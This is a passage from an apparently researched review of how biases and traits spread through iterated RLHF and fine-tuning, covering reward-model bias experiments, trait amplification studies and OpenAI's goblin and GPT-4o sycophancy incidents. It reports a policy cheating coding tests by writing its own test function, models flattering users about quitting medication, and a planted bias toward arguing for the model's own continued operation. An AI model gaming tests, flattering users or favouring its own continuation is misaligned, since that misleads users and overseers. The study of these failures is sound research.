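After training, the policies answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared their answers without being told which policy produced each one.

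| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO without them against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences against FPO without them | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The second row is weak evidence because each policy comes from a single training run, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 6% of the time if the two policies were equally good. The size of the first result also seems to depend on details of the experiment. An earlier version of the paper, with a different judge and slightly different training, reported a win rate of 56.6% with true preferences. In that version, the method without true preferences was the penalty that treats all answers as overrated, and it won 50.9% of the time, no better than chance.

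Factors other than foresight could explain even the 63.2% result. FPO with true preferences used the frozen model's preferences over all eight candidates for each prompt, or 4,000 answers in total, while standard training used them only to label 500 pairs. A fairer baseline would use the extra labels to train the reward model or to choose the answer directly. The frozen model is also the policy's starting point, so a correction based on its preferences pulls the policy back towards that point, much as a KL penalty would.

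The judge's instructions may also have helped, because they were to punish confident false statements and didn't mention unhelpful refusals. In five of the ten examples printed in the paper, the policy trained with true preferences declined to answer or said it had no information. One of those five questions was to fill in the missing word in the name of a Gulf state, the "United what?", and the standard policy answered it correctly.

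None of these comparisons shows alignment collapse. That would require evidence that the standard policy's answers got worse as retraining went on, or ended up worse than the original model's. The win rates show only a relative gain, because they compare the trained policies with one another. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so there is no sign that standard training did broad damage that FPO avoided.

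### How much the theory covers

The derivation assumes that the reward model has a single best set of weights for any policy. Large neural networks usually have many equally good sets, and the set that training finds depends on the initial weights, so φ*(θ) isn't well defined. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this. Their language-model experiment is closer to the assumption than normal practice because they trained only the reward model's last layer, for which the Bradley–Terry loss has no separate local minima.

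The experiment fits the other main assumption much less well. The game requires the reward model to train nearly to convergence between policy updates, but each model took one small step for every four prompts, or about 125 steps in all. The whole experiment took about ten hours, with the training on a laptop. Other work that treats RLHF as a two-level problem has similar weaknesses. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) criticises earlier analyses for relying on idealised settings or on assumptions that don't carry over directly to language models.

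A more basic limitation is that the full gradient improves F, which is still the reward model's score. Gauthier and colleagues concede that a higher F need not mean a higher true utility. They argue that foresight keeps the policy in regions where the reward model has plenty of data and is more reliable, which is plausible but isn't part of the theorem. Their proof that ordinary training ends at the wrong point covers only the idealised linear loop. The theory therefore shows one way retraining can preserve or strengthen errors, but not how often this happens in real language models.

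### Reweighting old labels instead

FPO changes the policy's reward, whereas Ackermann and colleagues use importance weighting to make the reward model's old preference pairs match the current policy. Their method doesn't require the true utility, but it still leaves out the missing gradient term, because the reweighted loss estimates the same L(θ, φ) and the policy still trains as if the reward model were fixed.

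Its reported gains are larger than those of FPO without true preferences, though the tasks differ. In summarisation, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% under standard PPO, averaged over three runs. A gold reward model was used to score the results.

It isn't clear how much of the method's gain comes from the weights. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. The method also moves the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the original reward model. The full method reached 68.6% after one reweighting and 71.7% after two, so about two thirds of the gain came from moving the reference.

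## When better answers also carry a bias

In the linear loop that Gauthier and colleagues analysed, a worthless feature gains weight because it appears alongside a useful one. Hahm and colleagues followed a similar error through the training of a language model, from the preference pairs to the final policy. They prepared a policy whose better answers tended to contain an irrelevant marker, the word "AI". At the start, about a fifth of its answers contained the marker. They call what followed "alignment tampering", although it requires only a correlation between quality and the marker, not intent.

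### From the labels to the policy

The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. Only the winner had the marker in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the loser had it in 0.12%, or about six pairs. Hahm and colleagues also asked 20 people to pick the best and worst answers to about 1,000 of the prompts, and the corresponding figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

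When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the marker 79.4% of the time, so a preference for the word doesn't explain these choices. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels learned the opposite preference, scoring the marked answer higher in 76.9% of 1,000 matched pairs.

The share of answers with the marker then rose from 0.19 to 1.00 under both reinforcement learning and DPO, and from 0.20 to 0.60 under best-of-16. Quality, as judged by GPT-4.1, also rose, so a developer who tracked only quality would have considered the run successful. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with nine more harmful biases, including brand promotion, political propaganda and arguments by the model for its own continued operation, and all nine became more common.

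### Labels that leave out the reason

A preference label records which answer won, but not why. Suppose a reward model computes

r = a × quality + b × marker

and in every pair the winner is one unit better and also has the marker. The score difference is a + b, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends on nothing else. Weights of 4 and 0 fit the labels exactly as well as 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. If both weights start at zero, each training step raises them equally, so the marker ends up with half the credit.

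In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an irrelevant feature gains weight. It may predict the winner directly, or it may correlate with real quality and pick up some of quality's predictive power. Both depend on how the pairs are distributed, so the feature keeps its weight even with unlimited data from the same source. The reward model needs pairs that separate the feature from quality, such as a good answer without the marker against a poor one with it, and the prepared policy almost never supplied them.

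### Why unbiased reward models raised the bias too

Hahm and colleagues next ran best-of-N sampling with four published reward models that had not been trained on the prepared policy's answers. In matched pairs, all four gave higher scores to answers without the marker, but the marker became more common as N grew. The table compares them with the reward model trained on the biased pairs. The last two columns give the average score of marked answers minus that of unmarked ones. Each model has its own scale, so only the signs are comparable between rows.

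| Reward model | Prefers the marked answer in matched pairs | Score gap, matched pairs | Score gap, policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased pairs | 76.9% | +0.61 | +8.48 |
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.06 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

The signs flip because the policy's marked answers were much better than its unmarked ones. Suppose a good answer scores 8 points, a poor one scores 2, and the reward model subtracts 1 point for the marker. A good answer with the marker then scores 7, which still beats a poor answer without it. A good answer without the marker would score 8, but the policy rarely writes one.

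Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under weak optimisation, the frequency p of a yes-or-no trait changes by about

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it) / β

Both averages are taken over the starting policy's answers, so a trait can spread either because the reward model directly scores it higher or because the policy's better answers tend to have it. The first row of the table suggests that the second cause dominated even for the biased reward model. The marker seems to add about 0.6 points, compared with a total gap of 8.5. This comparison is rough because the matched pairs came from a different model.

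Hahm and colleagues prepared two more policies to test whether the correlation was necessary. In the first, marked answers were only slightly better than unmarked ones, and best-of-16 still raised the marker's share from 11.0% to 33.2%. In the second, quality was about equal, and the share didn't rise. Among preference pairs in which only one answer had the marker, the marked answer won 97% with the first policy and 38% with the second. A slight advantage was enough because a label gives a narrow win the same weight as a wide one, so marked answers that were consistently a little better won almost every pair.

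The tests with outside reward models used only best-of-N, which selects from answers the policy can already write. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so with enough training the policy might produce good answers that lack the marker, and the outside models would then score those answers higher.

### Five rounds of retraining

One might expect retraining to help, since the annotator preferred unmarked answers when content was similar. Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds using the recipe that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues, which kept every label and reset the policy each round. After each round, the best version of the policy answered 2,560 new prompts, and they added GPT-4.1's rankings of those answers to the dataset.

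In rounds two and three, the marker spread about as fast as in round one. It spread more slowly in round four and was largely suppressed in round five, but quality also improved more slowly in that round. The make-up of the preference pairs changed as follows:

| Round | Only the winner marked | Both marked | Neither marked | Only the loser marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 3.1% | 55.6% | 0.12% |
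| 2 | 28.5% | 34.4% | 37.0% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 49.7% | 27.8% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 59.4% | 22.2% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 64.5% | 18.6% | 0.04% |

Hahm and colleagues attribute the improvement to the falling share of pairs in which only the winner is marked. But that share fell only because the dataset tripled in size over the five rounds. The number of such pairs grew from about 2,110 to 2,590, while the number of pairs that count against the marker stayed at roughly six. Each round's best policy used the marker in nearly every answer, so almost all the new pairs had it on both sides and gave no direct evidence about it.

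Dilution could still help the reward model. When both answers have the marker, only quality can explain the label, so these pairs raise the quality weight a and leave the marker weight b unchanged. Once a reaches 4, quality alone brings the loss down to 0.02 on a pair where only one answer has the marker, so such pairs then raise b very little.

That account doesn't fit the slower gains in quality, though. Every round restarted from the prepared policy, in which quality and the marker were still linked. If the reward model had only become better at recognising quality, it would have pushed this policy towards marked answers as quickly as before, or rewarded good unmarked answers if any appeared during training. Quality should have risen quickly either way. It seems more likely that the fifth reward model gave a weaker signal overall, perhaps because most of its new pairs compared answers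 of similar quality. If so, longer training might have brought the marker back. Testing the fifth reward model on the matched pairs would help settle this.

### Other remedies

Hahm and colleagues also tried three reward models designed to resist irrelevant features. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. InfoRM is trained to compress its representation of each answer and keep only what helps predict the label. RRM adds training pairs in which the rejected answer is a response to a different prompt, so that features unrelated to the prompt appear in both preferred and rejected answers.

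| Reward model | Prefers the marked answer in matched pairs | Highest share of marked answers under PPO | Win rate against the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 96.8% | 1.00 | above 0.90 |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.67 | 0.70 |

WARM failed because all its members learned from the same labels and so shared the same error. InfoRM keeps information that helps predict the labels, and since the marker does help predict them, InfoRM is likely to keep it too. RRM reduced the reward model's preference for the marker the most, but quality and the marker still occurred together in the prepared policy's answers. InfoRM and RRM both slowed the spread of the marker, but they also lost much of the gain in quality.

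A more direct approach is to add the missing comparisons. Moya and colleagues use "ties", pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature, with each answer labelled the winner half the time. If the reward model scores the two answers 2 points apart, the average loss is 1.13. The loss falls to 0.69 when the scores are equal, so training removes the gap. Under the paper's assumptions, ties with large gaps reduce the bias most on average, and choosing them achieved similar reductions with fewer ties than random selection. However, developers must already know which feature to target and be able to change it without changing the answer's quality.

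They could instead subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer with the trait. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops the trait from spreading:

penalty = β × log(M₁ / M₀)

M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) with and without the trait, as in the rule for how far a trait spreads. In the earlier example, with scores of 7 and 2 and β = 1, the penalty is 5 points. This lowers the good marked answer's score to 2, so both the marker and the good answers that carry it stop spreading. Quality can then improve only if training finds good answers without the marker. This would explain why remedies that change only the reward had such large drawbacks here.

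Even successfully correcting one bias may introduce another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. The last two changes did not appear without the penalty. The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution. They recommend measuring several traits in the answers of a policy trained on the corrected reward, because tests on a fixed set of answers can miss the new bias.

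### How typical is the prepared policy?

Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether this problem arises naturally. Their main policy is an extreme case, since the marked answer won 99.7% of the pairs in which only one answer had the marker. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, which developers use to train many open reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. A reward model with no other information about the answers would give structure a bonus of 0.64 and jargon 0.18, compared with 5.8 for the marker in the prepared data.

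Small imbalances may still matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to answers while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and four reward models trained on the Skywork data disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the resulting pairs. The label imbalance may not be the only cause, because the models could have developed a bias toward technical language before any training on preference data. Further training on pairs that label the altered answer as worse reduced the average disagreement across five such features from 39.4% to 32.5%.

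Two of Hahm and colleagues' experiments come closer to normal practice. In the first, they trained two ordinary policies, which had no link between quality and the marker, against reward models fitted to the biased pairs. The marker's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. This shows that a biased dataset can pass its bias on to a different model, though the effect was far smaller than in the prepared policy.

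In the second, they mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, amplification was about as strong as with the original biased dataset. This is worrying for developers who reuse preference data, though the added pairs were all one-sided. A natural habit such as using lists will also appear in many losing answers, which gives a reward model some evidence against it.

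The correlation can also come from the prompts. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the model was rewarded only for being correct, with no errors in the reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. It didn't when they were right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, or 10% of the time.

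Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next. For a trait that can be read directly from the answer, it becomes

change in the trait's average = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when training favours answers with more of the trait, whatever the reason. In a simulation where the reward depended only on quality, traits that correlated positively with quality spread, and those that correlated negatively declined. The equation accounts for the change between two versions of a policy but doesn't forecast later changes, because the correlation can shift during training.

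## Repeated fine-tuning that mostly does not amplify traits

In Hahm and colleagues' five rounds, the labels favoured the marker from the start, so its spread doesn't show that repetition alone strengthens a trait. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested repetition more directly in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further). They planted a trait in a model, trained a second model on the first one's outputs, a third on the second one's, and so on. In most runs, the trait stayed about the same or faded.

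### Planting a trait and passing it on

The seven traits were superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical, gushing tone ("bliss"), sycophancy, hopelessness, cynicism about human nature, misaligned advice such as risky investment tips, and pessimism about the shares of the chip maker NVIDIA. Roe and colleagues planted each trait by training on a small set of examples written by language models, sometimes fewer than 20. They then ran the loop in three settings:

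| Setting | What each new model trains on | Models | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation of example answers | the last model's answers to questions about everyday dilemmas | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.3-70B | all seven |
| Synthetic documents | free-form texts that the last model wrote from a neutral opening | Llama-3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen3 (8B and 32B) | bliss, misalignment, NVIDIA |
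| DPO | pairs in which the last model's answer beats the initial model's | Qwen3-4B | lucky, bliss, misalignment, cynicism |

In the standard versions of the first two settings, every cycle starts from a fresh copy of the initial model, so the trait can pass from one cycle to the next only through the text. In the main DPO setting, each cycle continues training the model from the previous cycle.

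For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A run counted as showing amplification if the trait score in any cycle from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the score just after planting. This rule can't detect growth in a model that already scores above 85 just after planting. The NVIDIA scores are also hard to interpret, because the questions were about things like strange car noises and road trips, and the judge scored general caution.

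### Why copies usually don't grow stronger

Only 12 of the 270 document runs showed amplification: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. Training models to imitate chat answers gave similar results. When each new model trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, bliss stayed roughly level, and with enough examples to plant the trait, it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

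A simple model explains why fading is the usual failure. Each new model starts at the initial model's level of the trait, s₀, and moves towards the level s in its training data. If it closes a fraction a of that gap, its own level is

s_next = s₀ + a(s − s₀)

Suppose planting puts the trait 60 points above the initial level. If a = 0.9, about 32 of those points remain after six cycles and 7 after twenty. If a = 0.99, about 49 remain after twenty cycles. The trait grows only if the copies show it more strongly than their training data does. More data should bring a closer to 1, which is consistent with the steadier scores in the larger runs.

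The rises that occurred mostly involved tiny datasets. The lucky trait grew with 24 planting examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 planting examples it fell to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. Chance may explain much of this. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 typically differs from the true share by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. Even if every model copied its sample perfectly, these errors would add up to a typical drift of about 21 points over six cycles with 30 answers each, and 4 points with 1,000. This drift is as likely to lower the trait as to raise it, and imperfect copying lowers it further.

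### Repeating the rare rises

Roe and colleagues reran the SFT settings that had produced amplification, changing only the random seeds. When they kept the same planted model, 43 of 170 reruns amplified the trait again. When they also replanted the trait with a new seed, only 1 of 170 did.

The second figure makes amplification look rarer than it is. For hopelessness, raising the number of planting examples from 14 to 16 took the model from the 5% threshold to the 40% one. Because the trait was so sensitive to small changes, replanting with a different seed often left the model without it, so there was nothing to amplify. The paper acknowledges this. The reruns with the same planted model are therefore a better test of whether an existing trait grows, although they cover only settings chosen because they had amplified once.

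The results of those reruns also varied greatly by trait. Hopelessness grew again in 36 of 60 reruns, while the other traits together grew again in only 7 of 110, including none of the 20 for lucky. Chance could reasonably explain the original growth in lucky, but it is unlikely to explain the growth in hopelessness.

Hopeless models often ended up repeating phrases such as "I'm sorry, I'm sorry", and the amplified lucky model wrote strings of clover and sparkle emojis. Roe and colleagues call this loss of coherence a natural shield, because a developer is unlikely to release such a model. This protection depends on someone looking at the output, and it was only partly effective against sycophancy. The amplified sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users' plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. This exception is worrying because human raters may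 reward sycophancy.

### A preference keeps pushing

Only DPO that continued from the previous model amplified traits reliably. Bliss rose strongly, lucky rose in most configurations, cynicism rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose at all. An online summary by some of the researchers, also titled *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, includes sycophancy among the amplified traits, but the paper reports no DPO runs for that trait.

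Imitation training stops strengthening a trait once the new model matches the examples it imitates. Training on preference pairs can keep strengthening it. If the preferred answer shows the trait slightly more than the rejected one, training strengthens the trait in the policy, which then generates the next cycle's preferred answers.

Soubki and colleagues track traits with the Price equation, whose covariance term reflects the same difference. The covariance is zero on average when a model trains on a random sample of its own answers, because random sampling does not favour answers with more of the trait, but it is positive in every cycle when labels favour the trait.

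Continuing training from the last model wasn't enough by itself to amplify traits. Roe and colleagues found no clear amplification when they trained one model on its own documents without restarting it, and according to the summary, continued SFT didn't reproduce the DPO result either.

The DPO models also kept more of their coherence. GPT-4o-mini still rated most amplified answers as coherent, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle in the example the paper examines. Variety increased along with the trait, as measured by the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. Variety fell only in the three runs that lost most of their coherence. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the continuing policies lost variety when they failed. Checking whether answers are becoming repetitive could therefore miss this kind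 of amplification.

### What a reset removes

When every DPO cycle started from the initial model, amplification mostly disappeared. It occurred only with a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per cycle, and even then the trait stopped rising after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues conclude that resetting the model between cycles is an effective defence.

The DPO loss itself doesn't explain why. As with Mutual-Taught's labels, the scores that best fit "last model beats initial model" are log(π_last/π_initial). The ideal DPO policy is then

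π_next = π_ref × (π_last/π_initial)^(1/β) / Z

where π_ref is the model that the cycle starts from. Suppose the last model differs from the initial one only in having 1.1 times the odds of showing a trait, and β = 0.1. After ideal training, the odds are 1.1¹¹, or about 2.9 times the initial model's, if the cycle continues from the last model. If it restarts, they are 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6 times. Ideal training would amplify the trait almost as fast with resets as without them.

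Real training was far from this ideal. Most cycles made a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs at a low learning rate, which can change a model only slightly. These small changes add up when each cycle continues from the last model, but are lost when the model is reset. This would explain why the exception needed more training per cycle and why it soon stopped rising. It also suggests that a developer who resets the policy but trains it for much longer each cycle may get less protection than the study implies.

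The reset runs were also an easy test in that planting with DPO had barely raised the trait scores above the initial model's, so the first preferred answers differed only slightly from the rejected ones. Planting a stronger trait before resetting would show whether the data alone could sustain it.

Resets also prevent improvements from accumulating, so the researchers describe them in their summary as "likely unrealistic" for model providers. The paper's more modest suggestion is to limit how many DPO cycles build on one another.

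### No judge and no reward model

Roe and colleagues never trained a reward model, so their study doesn't show what happens when developers retrain one between cycles. No person or model compared the answers in the DPO pairs either. The newest model's answer was always marked as preferred, regardless of its quality. The researchers present this as a simplified picture of users who come to prefer whatever the newest model writes. Mutual-Taught also treats the newest model's answer as the better one, but it adds safeguards against bad updates.

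This design keeps the pressure on a trait unusually constant. The rejected answers come from the initial model, which rarely shows the trait, so the two answers in a pair always differ in it. In ordinary iterated RLHF, both answers usually come from recent policies, so pairs that differ in the trait become rare once nearly all answers show it. A real annotator could also start to reject the trait when it becomes extreme. One variant was closer to normal practice because it took the rejected answers from the model before last. It also amplified the lucky trait, but it still always treated the newer answer as the preferred one.

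In the imitation experiments, models trained on unfiltered samples of earlier answers, but developers often keep only the answers that a reward model scores highly. Suppose 20% of answers have a trait and the filter keeps those answers twice as often as the rest. If the model copies the filtered answers perfectly, the odds of the trait double each cycle, and its share rises to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%. Resetting the model each cycle wouldn't stop this, because each fresh copy would learn the trait from the filtered answers.

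Planted traits may also behave differently from a model's original biases. In imitation with resets, a fresh copy pulls the trait back towards the initial model's level. This works against a trait the initial model lacks, but would help preserve a bias it already has. Roe and colleagues cite two earlier works that found growth. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024) proves, in an idealised model of repeated learning, that biases present at the start grow. *Bias Amplification* (2025) found that a political bias grew as GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained repeatedly on its own political texts. The newer experiments show that growth isn't inevitable, but they don't rule it out for a model's original biases.

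The experiments were small, with noisy scores based on twelve questions per trait and prompts that were all single messages. But the researchers say they used extreme examples to plant the traits, and training data written entirely by models, because they saw no amplification under more realistic conditions. Mixing in human text would probably weaken a copied trait further. This argument doesn't cover a loop in which a reward model favours the trait, because that adds a pressure the imitation experiments lacked.

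### Selection within a reinforcement learning run

Reinforcement learning applies such a pressure at every update. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues examine why some traits become more common during this training. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent.

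*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking (reasoning about what will earn a reward) more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. An invented example shows why variety could matter. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates spread evenly over its environments. A habit that earns reward in only one environment gets reinforcement from 100 updates if there are 10 environments, but from only 10 updates if there are 100. A strategy that works in every environment can benefit from all 1,000 updates in both cases.

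How this applies to repeated rounds depends on what carries over between them. If each round continues from the last policy, several rounds are effectively one long run, and small pressures on a trait can accumulate. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, sycophancy built up this way over 100 updates without resets. In iterated RLHF, however, retraining the reward model between rounds can strengthen, weaken or reverse the pressure on a trait.

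## Two feedback loops in ChatGPT's training

Rewards can also push traits into commercial models. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases in ChatGPT. Between late 2025 and spring 2026, the model developed a habit of mentioning goblins, and an update in April 2025 made it flatter its users. Both accounts mix measurements with the company's inferences about causes.

### How the goblins spread

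According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear sign came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These are relative increases, so if one answer in 10,000 had contained "goblin" before the launch, fewer than three would have afterwards. The numbers didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

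The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users of the "Nerdy" personality. This personality added a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) telling the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

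The prompt asks for playful language, which explains part of that gap. To see whether training had added to it, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were.

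This comparison doesn't show that the word itself caused the extra reward. Answers containing "goblin" may have been more playful in other ways, in which case the word spread alongside the style OpenAI wanted, much as Hahm and colleagues' marker spread alongside quality. Scoring the same answers with "goblin" and with a neutral word in its place would distinguish between the two explanations.

### From one style to the others

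The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, the word's frequency might triple from 1% to 3% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. Training would have roughly this effect if it raised the log-odds of the word by the same amount under every prompt.

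OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise supports this, but the account does not describe a comparison run without the Nerdy reward. Such a run would help rule out another reward that favoured goblins in both settings.

OpenAI then describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word, and the word becomes more common in the model's training outputs. Some of those outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them uses the word more readily.

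OpenAI's search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. But OpenAI doesn't report what share of the data contained these words or how much the examples contributed to the habit, so the last step of the loop is an inference. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, imitation alone usually kept a trait at the same level or let it fade. Examples selected with the help of a biased reward could have a stronger effect.

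### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also filtered training data containing creature words and removed the reward that favoured them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered users a Nerdy option in GPT-5.5, but the model used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had.

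That increase is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It is weaker evidence for the fine-tuning loop, because the Nerdy reward may still have been used in training even though there was no Nerdy option at launch. GPT-5.5 may have learned the habit from the old reward, from the fine-tuning examples, or from both.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to turn the instruction off.

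Some outside evidence also comes from *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It quotes a statement from LM Arena, a site where people compare models, which had plotted the use of such words by successive GPT models and had no instruction against them on its side. The post also describes about an hour of failed attempts to get a goblin out of GPT models in simple one-turn chats, so the word may still have been rare in ordinary use.

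### A controlled test of the transfer

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a habit learned under one system prompt appears under others. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins. In one experiment, they trained models with a persona's prompt, with no system prompt, or with one and then the other. The table shows how often the resulting models mentioned goblins.

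| Goblin training | Under the persona's prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona's prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona's prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only under the persona's prompt kept the habit almost entirely within that persona. The same happened with a prompt that copied the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions, where the gap between the training prompt and the others was 62 percentage points. So the transfer OpenAI saw was not inevitable. But when a model had already learned the habit without a system prompt, persona training raised mentions outside the persona from 46.4% to 68.0%.

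Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a default persona influences all the others, so the effects of training that changes the default spread widely. Goblins in ChatGPT's general fine-tuning data could have made the effects of later Nerdy training spread more easily. The experiment can't confirm this, because it used imitation instead of reinforcement learning and put a goblin in every training answer.

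They also tested a KL penalty on changes in the model's behaviour under the default prompt. When they trained Qwen3-4B under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a policy could cheat on coding problems by writing its own test function. The new penalty cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2%. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2% with the penalty, 45.4% without it, and 38.0% before training. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. The new penalty stopped cheating even under the training prompt, so applying it to a style reward might remove the style as well as the leakage.

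### A new reward in GPT-4o

The flattery incident involved GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company fine-tunes its models on example answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These include measures of whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written guidelines, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the final model behaves.

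The April 2025 update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The account gives no formula or weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a balanced one, while the user signal scores it 3 points above. The total reward is a weighted average:

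| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user signal | Flattering answer's advantage | Share of flattering answers after ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | −0.2 | 3% |
| 70% | 30% | +0.2 | 65% |

In the last column, training starts from a policy that flatters in 20% of its answers, with β = 0.1. A small change in the weights reverses the direction of training, although neither signal has become more biased.

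OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

### What the tests missed

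Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new model. Both had good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and decided to launch because users had reacted well.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds detail from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a somewhat different account, saying that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that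 some testers were more worried about tone and style.

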